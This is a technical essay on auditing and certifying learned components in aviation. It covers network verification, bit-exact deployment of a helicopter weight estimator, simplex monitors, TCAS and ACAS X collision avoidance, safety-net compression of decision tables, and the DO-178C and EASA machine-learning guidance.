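Certified accuracy is more useful because it includes only images for which the network is right and a tool has proved its answer stable. One network in the competition, trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles, was right on 83.5 percent of 10,000 test images. With changes of up to 2/255, its certified accuracy was 66.0 percent, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.6 percent. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, had 57.2 percent ordinary accuracy and 35.5 percent certified accuracy. Developers may therefore have to accept lower ordinary accuracy to make a network more stable.

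Even certified accuracy is measured on test images, so it carries over to service only if those images are representative. A proof therefore does not replace the data audit. Proofs also often cover only tiny changes to the image, far smaller than those caused by fog or a dirty lens. In one group of problems about indoor robots, the winner solved 99 of 100, but the camera movements could be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

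Some properties come closer to correctness because they specify what the output should be over a whole range of inputs. The engineering company Collins Aerospace contributed the problems about aircraft parts, some of which require the predicted remaining life to stay within expected limits for given ranges of sensor readings. Another group of 60 problems checks that a network steering a taxiing aircraft keeps its output within a margin of a linear formula, and nine tools solved all of them. An auditor would want this kind of proof for a network that approximates a known function.

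The taxiing network had only four inputs because a second network generated the camera pictures from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The proofs therefore cover only the pictures that this generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others. Verification often involves this compromise because developers can state a meaningful property over a few physical quantities, while the network in service receives thousands of pixels.

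### From the trained model to the one that runs

All this evidence concerns one set of calculations, and the aircraft's computer may carry out slightly different ones. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact real arithmetic, whereas processors round. Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules for this reason. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly, but whether the counterexample is valid can still depend on which software runs the network.

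Delseny and colleagues set these implementation questions aside in 2021. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) examines them in detail. Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their total weight, so the team from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA trained a network to estimate it during take-off. The network takes as input 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. The researchers assumed that the function would need software level C.

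The strictest requirement was that the network on the avionics computer give the same output as the trained model, down to the last bit. If it does, the accuracy measured in the training environment also applies on board. Eight of the nine combinations of processor, compiler settings and number format tried met this requirement on the test data.

The ninth failed because of one compiler setting. A processor that calculates $a \times b + c$ normally rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. A fused multiply-add instruction rounds only once, at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01 in two steps, but 0.0088 in one. The fused result is more accurate, but it differs from the trained model's. When the researchers switched to strict arithmetic, which disables the instruction, the outputs matched again. An auditor should ask for the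 exact compiler settings as well as the source code and the weights.

The number format also limits how large an intermediate result can be. The original network contained functions without an upper limit, so its values could have overflowed. Valot and colleagues replaced these functions with ones that cut off at 0 and 1, then used interval bounds, as in the two-neuron example, to prove that every layer stays within the range of its number format. This changed the network's behaviour, and they note that such a change may require further training. The proof rules out overflow for all permitted inputs, which testing could not do, but it does not show that any estimate of the weight is right.

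Accuracy could not be checked against a known formula, so the requirements for it could only be statistical. The average error had to stay below 3 percent of the maximum take-off weight, and it came to 1.9 percent on a test set of 2,110 samples. However, a low average can still include some large errors. If one take-off in 100 were wrong by half the maximum weight, those errors would add only 0.5 percentage points to the average. A system that warns pilots about terrain would also need a limit on large errors.

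Another requirement is that the smallest possible change in the inputs barely changes the output. The researchers wrote it for every input in the permitted range, but their evidence is a statistical bound from samples. The bit-for-bit comparison likewise covers only the 2,110 inputs in the test set, although it would be surprising if identical operations matched on all of those and diverged on others. In both cases, an auditor should record that the evidence covers only some of the inputs the requirement applies to.

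One advantage of networks over many solvers is a more predictable running time. This network does the same number of calculations for every input, so its program adds almost no variation in running time. A solver that searches until it finds the best action may take much longer on hard cases, which may also be the urgent ones.

### A simpler monitor and a fallback

When engineers cannot prove that a learned component is safe, they can put a simpler system around it. In this arrangement, called a simplex architecture, a monitor checks each action, and a fallback controller takes over if the action could lead to danger. The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor and the fallback, which may be small enough to prove correct.

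A hypothetical self-driving car shows how the monitor decides. The car drives at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor acts once a second, and in between, the learned driver might accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. At that maximum, the car would cover 21 metres in the second and reach 22 metres per second. It would then need another 48.4 metres to stop, for a total of 69.4 metres.

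| Distance to the obstacle | What the monitor does |
| --- | --- |
| More than 69.4 metres | Leaves the learned driver in control, since braking one second later is still enough |
| 40 to 69.4 metres | Brakes now |
| Less than 40 metres | Brakes, although the car will hit the obstacle |

The monitor is designed for the worst that the learned driver could do in the next second, regardless of how the driver works. Retraining the driver therefore requires no new proof as long as the car's limits stay the same.

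The monitor's calculation is correct only if the measured distance is correct. If an obstacle is 65 metres away but the sensor reports 75, the monitor leaves the driver in control, and after a second of acceleration the car has 44 metres left but needs 48.4 to stop. Engineers can subtract the largest expected sensor error from every reading, though the car will then brake earlier and more often. This helps only if they know how large the error can be. If the monitor uses the same camera network as the driver, both may miss the same obstacle.

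In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues built a monitor and fallback for a 2016 version of ACAS X, the FAA's next-generation collision avoidance system, based on machine-checked proofs about aircraft motion. They simulated 12,109 encounters that passed through states where ACAS X gave advice that could end in a near-collision although safe advice existed. When sensor errors stayed within the proofs' assumptions, the fallback prevented every near-collision.

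The researchers next added the noise of the real tracking software, which the proofs had not allowed for. In one encounter, this noise made the horizontal distance between the aircraft appear to grow from 50 to 800 feet while they were getting closer. ACAS X alone now had near-collisions in about 90 percent of the selected encounters, and adding the verified controller halved that to about 45 percent. Under the proof's assumptions there would have been none, and the noisy inputs caused the entire difference.

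In their other experiment, which simulated 500,000 encounters typical of American airspace, the verified controller reduced the probability of a near-collision from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000, or by 3.6 percent. Given the reported standard deviations, part of this reduction could be chance. Kouskoulas and colleagues conclude that typical encounters rarely include the dangerous states in which the controller had helped so much. An auditor who saw only the average across typical encounters would have had little reason to ask for the controller or to suspect the fault it corrects.

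A fallback also needs a safe action to switch to. A car can often stop, although stopping in a tunnel or on a railway crossing creates a new danger. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be a manoeuvre that stays safe for as long as the encounter lasts. In ACAS X the pilot has to carry out the manoeuvre, and the proofs allow for a five-second delay before the pilot responds. In some states no available manoeuvre is certain to prevent a near-collision, so the controller chooses the one with the largest guaranteed vertical distance between the aircraft.

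## Aircraft collision avoidance through the three stages

Engineers have designed aircraft collision avoidance in three different ways. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners carry today, follows rules that people wrote. Its intended successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated from a model. Researchers have replaced such tables with neural networks, but so far only in simplified versions of the system.

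All three systems act mainly in the last minute before a possible collision, when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. They give the pilot a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb, descend or stop climbing.

### TCAS and its handwritten rules

Mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986 led the United States to require TCAS on large aircraft. TCAS starts by extending both flight paths as straight lines. It divides the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed, so two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart that close at 480 knots have 30 seconds left. If the remaining time and the expected miss distance are both below their thresholds, TCAS chooses an advisory. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the choice as two steps:

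1. TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after five seconds because the pilot needs time to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft.
2. In that direction, it picks the mildest advisory that gives the required distance. In one example, the requirement is 400 feet. Telling the pilot to stop climbing is not enough, but a descent at 1,500 feet per minute is, so TCAS does not ask for 2,500.

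The full logic is far longer because the simple version has many exceptions. For instance, at a closing speed of 30 knots, the calculated time falls below 35 seconds only when the other aircraft is within about 1,800 feet. The designers therefore added a second calculated time, which reaches zero when the other aircraft enters a safety zone. The specification of the logic is 744 pages long, according to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, a paper from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR).

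An auditor can read these rules, but they mix the three stages. The five-second delay is a claim about pilots and belongs to the model, while the 400 feet is a judgement about safety and belongs to the problem definition. TCAS is also strongly biased against advisories that make the aircraft cross each other's altitude, and this bias acts as a penalty that nobody has to quantify. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) says that TCAS contains "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". When engineers tried to correct one part of the logic, the change had unexpected effects on other parts.

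Two accidents show how such a system can fail at different stages. Before a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, following an air traffic controller's instruction. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the logic did not allow this because it was based on a model in which pilots obey. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington although TCAS performed as intended. Katz and colleagues see this as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters, which would change the problem definition.

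Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews respond. Its more common fault is unnecessary alerts. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) analysed more than four years of American advisories and found that about half came from aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically, with the pilots watching each other's aircraft.

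### ACAS X and its computed table

The 2010 report, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory for the FAA, proposed that engineers instead build models of the sensors, pilots and aircraft, and that a computer find the logic that performs best under those models. Kochenderfer and colleagues argued that safety experts could easily examine such models because engineers can build them from operational data. If the airspace changed, engineers would update the models and run the optimisation again.

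The proposal also requires people to state what they want. In the report's simplest version, a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of $\lambda$. Since people find it hard to say how many false alerts are as bad as one collision, the report suggests choosing the $\lambda$ that gives the desired level of safety.

The report also warned that engineers may not be able to read the resulting logic directly. The safety community would then need confidence in the method that produced it, and certification would still rely mainly on simulations and flight tests.

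ACAS X put the proposal into practice as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. It has four parts:

- The state, for vertical advisories, consists of the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. For horizontal advisories, it consists of the range, bearing, relative heading, both speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they lose their vertical separation.
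- The actions are the possible advisories and staying silent.
- The transition probabilities describe what may happen next. The other aircraft accelerates at random, with an average of zero, and the pilot responds after a random delay.
- The costs are large for a near-collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

Because $\tau$ counts down, the computer can begin at the end and work backwards. This method is called dynamic programming. It uses the recursion from the audit of algorithms, with the remaining time written separately from the rest of the state $x$:

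$$Q_\tau(x,a) = C(x,a) + \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, \min_{a'} Q_{\tau-1}(x',a')$$

In a small invented example, altitude comes in levels. If the aircraft is on the other aircraft's level when the time runs out, the cost is 1,000. Without an advisory, the aircraft keeps its level with probability 0.8 and drifts one level up or down with probability 0.1 each. A climb advisory costs 1 per step. It raises the aircraft one level with probability 0.9 and otherwise has no effect. The expected costs are:

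| Position | Silence, 1 step left | Climb, 1 step left | Silence, 2 steps left | Climb, 2 steps left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same level | 800 | 101 | 90.9 | 12 |
| One level above | 100 | 1 | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| Two levels above | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The 12 in the first row comes from the results for one step left. The advisory has a cost of 1. The aircraft reaches the next level with probability 0.9, where the best action has a cost of 1, and stays at its current level with probability 0.1, where the best action has a cost of 101. The expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 10.1 = 12. Two levels above, giving no advisory has a lower expected cost than advising a climb, so the computed logic does not alert.

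The real problem may need as many as 10 million states. According to the 2012 article, the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, the optimised logic may wait before alerting, because it will soon be clearer which aircraft will be higher. In a simplified version, the logic also issued no alerts in the last five seconds, because pilots in its model always took exactly five seconds to respond. Once the developers allowed faster responses, it alerted in those last seconds too. An auditor can trace odd behaviour in the table to a particular line of the model, which is rarely possible with TCAS.

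In flight, the sensors never give the exact state, so ACAS X works with a set of possible states and their probabilities. For each action, it averages the table's costs over these states, weighted by probability. It then adds penalties for things that are hard to express in the model, such as descending close to the ground, and picks the action with the lowest total. ACAS X therefore still contains a lot of handwritten logic. Stroeve counts 362 algorithms on 489 pages in the specification of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners.

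### Which numbers came from recorded data

Nobody fitted the ACAS X table to data directly, but an auditor who asks about each artefact in turn finds fitted numbers behind it:

| Artefact | Stage | Origin of the numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisories | Problem definition | ACAS Xa uses the same set as TCAS |
| Costs | Problem definition | Designers set them, then tuned them on simulation results |
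| Random accelerations and pilot delays | Modelling | Standard probability distributions with chosen settings |
| Encounter model used in testing | Modelling | Fitted to radar recordings |
| Table of expected costs | Algorithm choice | Computed from the costs and probabilities |

An encounter model describes statistically how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. To build one for ACAS X, engineers picked out the encounters in nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. They then fitted two Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on each other. One network generates the starting situation and preserves relationships such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. The other generates the changes from one moment to the next. Testers can draw any number of artificial encounters from the two networks.

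The developers used the encounter model to test the table, not in the recursion. But they spent 15 months alternating between simulations and adjustments to the logic, including its costs, so the radar recordings influenced the table indirectly. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, has a further weakness because, according to Stroeve, there were too few recordings of drone encounters, so its developers also used models of encounters between crewed aircraft.

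The published standards for ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu leave out the decision process and the costs. Manufacturers receive finished tables from RTCA, the American standards organisation. An auditor who has only these documents can check that an avionics unit looks up the right entry, but cannot recompute the entry or find out how many alerts the designers considered as bad as one collision. The design separates the three stages well, but the auditor needs the developers' records to benefit from that separation.

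### How ACAS X was tested and accepted

Testers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The risk ratio divides the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system by the probability without it, so lower is better. The 2012 article compared an early version of ACAS X with TCAS in simulation:

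| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 |
| Advisories when aircraft were 500 feet apart on purpose | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Advisories when aircraft were 1,000 feet apart on purpose | 2,023 | 444 |
| Advisories on approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

The risk ratios amount to a risk reduction of about 46 percent. Kochenderfer and colleagues also report 40 percent fewer alerts overall. ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches, which bring aircraft close together but are rarely dangerous, because the developers had not included them in the model used for the optimisation. Even a perfect optimisation could not have corrected this modelling fault.

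Crews then flew 279 scripted encounters in two developmental flight tests, which revealed several performance problems and helped the developers correct their simulators. A nine-month operational evaluation across the United States followed and led to changes in the tracking and in the alerts that only point out nearby traffic.

Meanwhile, committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots, controllers and airlines discussed the results, including evaluations by groups outside the design team. Once the committees agreed, RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the standard. The FAA has since issued a technical standard order on how to build compliant ACAS Xa units. Each installation still needs approval for the aircraft type.

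Katz and colleagues say that years of monitoring TCAS in service led to a dramatic reduction in undesired alerts from ACAS X, but they give no figure. The numbers from 2012 do not measure the version that the authorities accepted, so they are useful mainly for showing what kind of improvement the method can bring.

### The NLR's criticism

Stroeve objects that testers in these evaluations put great effort into varying the encounters but too little into sensor errors and pilots. They typically simulated each encounter once with perfect sensors, then added the altimeter error to the miss distance. This ignores the possibility that an error during the encounter changes the system's advice.

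In one of Stroeve's simulations, two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending and only one pilot follows the advisories. Without sensor errors, ACAS Xa first advises this pilot to keep descending, then reverses to a climb after five seconds, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart. Changing that distance by a typical altimeter error of 76 feet could not plausibly make it a near-collision. But when Stroeve included sensor errors during the encounter, in one run ACAS Xa advised the pilot to descend faster, and the aircraft nearly collided.

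Stroeve then compared the two methods on sets of 50,000 encounters. For aircraft on straight paths it made no difference. For the others, the estimated probability of a near-collision rose by these amounts when the altimeter errors acted during the encounter:

| Encounters with | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes of vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

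According to Stroeve, a possible explanation is that the developers tuned ACAS Xa on simulations that added the errors afterwards, so the tuning exploited a weakness of the test. Developers of learned components run the same risk when they keep reusing one test set. Stroeve therefore wants systems to be approved using different models from those used to design them.

The measurements support the criticism of the test method better than the explanation. The percentages are relative, and ACAS Xa already had considerably lower risks than TCAS in these encounters, so a larger percentage may still mean fewer near-collisions. Stroeve also did not weight the encounters by how often they happen in real traffic. A more direct test of the explanation would be to retune the costs with realistic errors in the simulator and see whether the gap closes.

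Pilots' responses mattered more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. In one simulated encounter, the aircraft passed 450 feet apart when one pilot ignored the advisory. When that pilot responded slowly instead, the aircraft nearly collided, because the manoeuvre clashed with what the other aircraft was doing by then. With the drone version, two drones whose operators strictly followed its guidance on keeping their distance could push each other sideways without either reaching its destination.

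Katz and colleagues report that the decision process includes random pilot delays and an averaging over possible states meant to deal with sensor errors, and that the flight tests used real sensors and real pilots. These are reasons to expect some robustness, but the 279 scripted encounters in those tests cannot measure how often a rare combination of errors and slow responses leads to a near-collision. That rate has to be estimated by simulation, and Stroeve's results suggest that the usual simulations underestimated it.

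### Networks in place of the table

Researchers first proposed neural networks for ACAS X to save memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw result of the optimisation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180, the horizontal table for ACAS Xu exceeds 2 gigabytes, and the whole system would need at least 4. A current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. The problem seems to affect mainly drones, since Stroeve gives 5 gigabytes for the ACAS Xu tables but only 80 megabytes for the ACAS Xa tables.

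A network that replaces a table must give the same advice as the table, but early proofs covered only part of this requirement. In 2017, researchers used the exact solver Reluplex to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. A typical property for a vertical system is that the network never advises a descent when both aircraft are level and the other is below. But a network can satisfy all ten properties and still disagree with the table in other situations.

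A safety net is a simpler way to make the network agree fully with the table. Developers train a network on the table, compare the two at every entry, and store the correct answer in a small table of exceptions wherever the two differ. In flight, the system checks the exceptions first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal advisories and VCAS for vertical ones. The study of ODD coverage used VCAS under the name VerticalCAS. HCAS has one network for each combination of eight values of $\tau$ and five previous advisories, and VCAS has one for each of nine previous advisories.

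| | HCAS | VCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | Range, bearing, relative heading | Altitude difference, two vertical speeds, time |
| Grid points for each network | 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 | 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers in each network | 3 layers of 100 nodes | 5 layers of 100 nodes |
| Grid points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
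| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers used every grid point for training, validation and testing. This would be a serious fault in most learned components, but it is appropriate here because the network is meant to compress a table that gives the right answer for every input on the grid. The network should therefore memorise the table, and comparing the two at every point tests the whole grid.

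The researchers tried 120 network designs and trained each five times. They got the best results with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes. Training the networks to output only the best advisory, rather than the expected cost of each one, cut the number of exceptions at least tenfold for smaller networks. The choice of design affects only the total size, because a worse network leaves more exceptions to store.

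An audit would need to resolve a discrepancy in the paper. Its comparison of designs reports that the VCAS networks leave a far smaller share of points to the exceptions than the HCAS networks, and offers two explanations. The final figures show the opposite, with exceptions making up 2.23 percent of points for VCAS (about 814,000) and 0.35 percent for HCAS (about 7,500).

The memory savings also look better than they are. Christensen and colleagues report that their total for HCAS is almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the 4 gibibytes of a full ACAS X table, and their total for VCAS slightly more than one. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS X. A plain table storing the winning advisory at each of their grid points, with one byte per point, would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets take. The researchers estimate that a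 more compact format for the exceptions would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB, only modestly smaller than the one-byte table. The study shows that the method works, but it is still unclear whether it saves memory on the full problem.

Speed is less of a concern. The system needs only one answer a second, and on a workstation processor each answer took about 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS. An avionics computer would be slower, but the time available is far longer than the workstation needed.

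### What agreement with the table leaves out

The guarantee covers only the grid points, and real aircraft are nearly always between them. The safety net rounds each real state to the nearest grid point. In HCAS the bearings are 9 degrees apart, so the rounding error can reach 4.5 degrees. At a range of 21,000 feet, that error puts the other aircraft up to 1,650 feet to one side of its true position, more than three times the horizontal distance that defines a near-collision.

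With the original tables, ACAS X instead interpolates between the costs at neighbouring grid points. In an invented example, an aircraft is almost midway between two points. At the slightly nearer one, silence has a cost of 5 and climbing a cost of 6. At the other, silence has a cost of 200 and climbing a cost of 6. Interpolation gives silence a cost of about 100, so ACAS X advises a climb. A safety net uses only the nearer point and stays silent. Its networks no longer output costs, so it also can't average them when the sensor data fit several possible states. A safety net can therefore match the table at every grid point and still behave differently from ACAS X in flight.

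An earlier study of safety nets, by Damour and colleagues in 2021, dealt with the space between the points. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the researchers divided the inputs into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes and used formal verification to check whether every advisory the network could give in each box was consistent with the table. They tried a fast method first and passed the undecided boxes to Reluplex and another exact solver. Boxes without a proof went into the safety net. The best networks agreed with the table on about 95 percent of the boxes. The exceptions took up 39 to 162 kilobytes, but the networks needed 122 to 218 megabytes.

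That guarantee is stronger because it holds throughout each box, but the study covered only horizontal advisories, one pair of constant speeds and $\tau = 0$. The 2026 study covers all the values of $\tau$ on its grid and both directions, but only at individual points. Christensen and colleagues leave extending it to continuous regions for future work.

Both studies also simplified the problem. In HCAS, each aircraft always flies at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues say that a safety net for a real system would be considerably larger. They estimate that a comparable grid for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, about 22,000 times as many as HCAS. For ACAS Xa, they estimate 130 million points, about 32 times as many as VCAS.

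A safety net uses the table as its specification, so it cannot correct a mistake made when people set the costs or built the model. If the table alerts too often on parallel approaches, so will the copy. The 2016 version of ACAS X that Kouskoulas and colleagues tested sometimes gave dangerous advice when safe advice was available. A perfect copy of that version would give the same advice, and comparing it with the table would not reveal the errors.

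## How aviation certifies learned components

The networks that copy collision avoidance tables are still at the research stage. To put one in an aircraft, a manufacturer would have to show that it meets a series of standards developed for hand-written software.

### From aircraft function to code

The chain of standards starts with ARP4754, the SAE guideline for developing aircraft and their systems. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail, and give each an assurance level that matches the severity of the failure. They then divide the functions among systems and the systems into items, which are individual pieces of software or hardware. Each item inherits requirements and an assurance level. DO-178C then covers the software, and DO-254 covers the electronic hardware.

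For the helicopter weight network from the audit of algorithms, the function could be to warn the crew about terrain. The warning system needs the helicopter's weight, because a heavy helicopter climbs more slowly. The network that estimates the weight is one item in that system, and Valot and colleagues assumed level C for it.

Under DO-178C, developers write high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from. The standard has 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Some of the level C objectives work for a network and others do not:

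| Objective | Result for the weight network |
| --- | --- |
| High-level requirements trace to the system's requirements | Works, although the main requirement is statistical: an average error below 3 percent of the maximum take-off weight |
| Low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones | Fails. The weights determine the error, and no reviewer can tell from them whether it stays below 3 percent |
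| Source code complies with the low-level requirements | Works. The code only multiplies, adds and applies limits |
| Tests run every statement in the code | Works on paper, but a few take-offs are enough |
| The program runs correctly on the target computer | Works |

Testing every statement in a program is meant to expose code that no requirement explains. In a neural network, any unwanted behaviour is encoded in the weights, and the same few statements process all of them. Full statement coverage is therefore not evidence that the network is free of learned shortcuts.

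SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning. Existing standards make three assumptions that a trained model does not meet. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), list them: engineering starts from knowledge, people design the software so that other people can understand it, and source code traces to functional requirements.

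Valot and colleagues found it unclear how to connect the network's requirements to DO-178C, so they used them directly as high-level requirements. They treated the weights as "parameter data items", a DO-178C category for data that influence a program without changing its code. The computer verifies a checksum of the weights when it powers on. An auditor can then trace every weight on board to a number in a controlled file, but needs other evidence to show why those numbers keep the error below 3 percent.

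### EASA's levels of AI

EASA's answer is its concept paper on machine learning, whose Issue 02 (2024) sorts applications by how much authority the human hands over. The examples here are invented:

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A, human augmentation | The human | The human | Marking the runway in a camera picture |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | The human, with the system's suggestions | The human | Suggesting an airport for a diversion |
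| 2A, cooperation | The human, or the system under the human's direction | The system may act, but the human can override it | Taxiing along a route the pilot chose |
| 2B, collaboration | Human and system, with a shared goal | Either, but the human can override the system | Replanning an approach together |
| 3A, supervised automation | The system | The system, with a human as safeguard | A drone that avoids traffic and alerts a remote operator if it cannot |
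| 3B, unsupervised automation | The system | The system | The same drone without an operator |

Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2, where EASA considers accountability unchanged because the human keeps full oversight. EASA expects Level 3 to raise new questions about who is accountable.

These levels are separate from the software levels A to E, which depend on severity. A system that only advises the pilot is Level 1, but if the pilot relies on it in fog, a missed alert could be catastrophic. EASA therefore adjusts its objectives according to both. For now, it will accept supervised learning only up to software level C, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. Its reasons are that there is little operational experience and that there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at the higher levels.

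### The W-shaped process

Ordinary development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements through design to code, then back up through tests against each level. For learned components, EASA puts two Vs side by side. The first ends with a trained model that has passed its tests in the training environment. The second turns this model into aircraft software and tests it again. Before any of this, the developer submits a plan for learning assurance, EASA's name for the activities that justify confidence in a trained model.

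The last column is not part of EASA's scheme. It assigns each step to a decision stage:

| Step | What the developer does | Decision stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Requirements and architecture | Writes and validates the requirements, the ODD and the data quality requirements | Problem definition, with the data requirements belonging to modelling |
| 2. Data management | Collects, labels, prepares and splits the data | Modelling |
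| 3. Learning process management | Chooses the kind of model, the loss function and the measures of success | Problem definition for the loss function, otherwise as in step 4 |
| 4. Training | Fits the weights | Modelling for a network that estimates a state, algorithm choice for one that outputs an action |
| 5. Verification of the learning process | Tests the trained model's performance, stability and robustness | As in step 4 |
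| 6. Implementation | Converts the model into software for the target computer | Algorithm choice |
| 7. Verification and integration of the running model | Shows that the converted model still behaves as required | Algorithm choice |
| 8. Independent verification of data and learning | Checks that the team carried out steps 2 to 5 properly | As in the steps under review |
| 9. Verification of the requirements | Tests the whole component against step 1 | Problem definition |

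Most of EASA's new guidance concerns modelling, and the least concerns requirements, the stage where a missing hazard is hardest to notice. EASA leaves the validation of requirements to traditional methods, plus an expert review of the ODD. Developers have to define a concept of operations, an operational domain for the whole system and a narrower ODD for the learned part, but according to Werner, EASA gives them no further guidance on how to do this.

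The steps also form loops, which can change the problem definition. EASA allows the ODD to be narrower than the system's operating conditions, so that it covers only those in which the model performs well enough. Valot and colleagues plan a similar restriction, using simple rules to mark the weight estimate as invalid where data are scarce or the network behaves poorly. Restricting the model's use in this way is sensible, but a team could also pass a failed test by removing the conditions that caused the failure. An auditor should compare successive versions of the ODD and ask what the crew will rely on instead in each excluded condition.

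EASA may also accept some overlap between training and test data for less critical applications. This would save little work and weaken the most direct evidence about the network, so an auditor has good reason to resist it.

### The weight network's evidence

The network met its limit on the average error and explained 84.9 percent of the variation in the true weight, above the required 80 percent. But the average error, 1.9 percent of the maximum weight, was measured on 2,110 test samples and could be low by luck. Valot and colleagues therefore drew errors at random from the test results, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did this 10,000 times and concluded with 99 percent confidence that the average error over all take-offs would be below 2.0 percent.

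They also calculated how many samples they needed to know the average error to within 5 percent of its value:

$$n > \left(\frac{2.576\,\sigma}{0.05 \times \text{average error}}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the errors, and 2.576 corresponds to 99 percent confidence. The paper gives $\sigma$ as 0.05 and reports a minimum of 1,811 samples, which the 2,110 samples exceed. However, putting 0.05 and the average error of 0.019 into the formula gives about 18,400.

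The two numbers are probably on different scales. The network's raw output runs from 0 for a helicopter without fuel or payload to 1 for the maximum weight, so 0.05 on that scale is less than 5 percent of the maximum weight. The resampling result supports this explanation, since a spread of 5 percent of the maximum weight would have put the upper bound at about 2.2 percent. The conclusion therefore probably holds, but in a real certification project an auditor would need the developers to correct the calculation.

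Both calculations also assume that future take-offs resemble the ones in the test set. The design includes a second network to flag unfamiliar inputs, which learns without labels. EASA limits such unsupervised learning to level D, so the second network could not reach the level assumed for the network it protects. Valot and colleagues suggest combining the two networks in one component later, which might limit the whole component to level D.

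In the second V, the team generated much of the code with a qualified tool, meaning one whose development evidence justifies skipping some checks of its output. An auditor will find this part of the project familiar, and the existing standards still work well for it.

### What Proposed Issue 03 adds

In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. A symbolic system draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. People can read these, but nobody has written out every conclusion the system might reach.

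*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes several further changes. A new Level 0 covers systems that only analyse information in the background. The weight network might belong there if its output goes only to another system. For Level 3, the draft describes two kinds of oversight: remote, in which a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and delegated, in which an independent system supervises. Delegated oversight resembles the monitor in a simplex architecture and has the same weakness if both systems depend on the same sensors.

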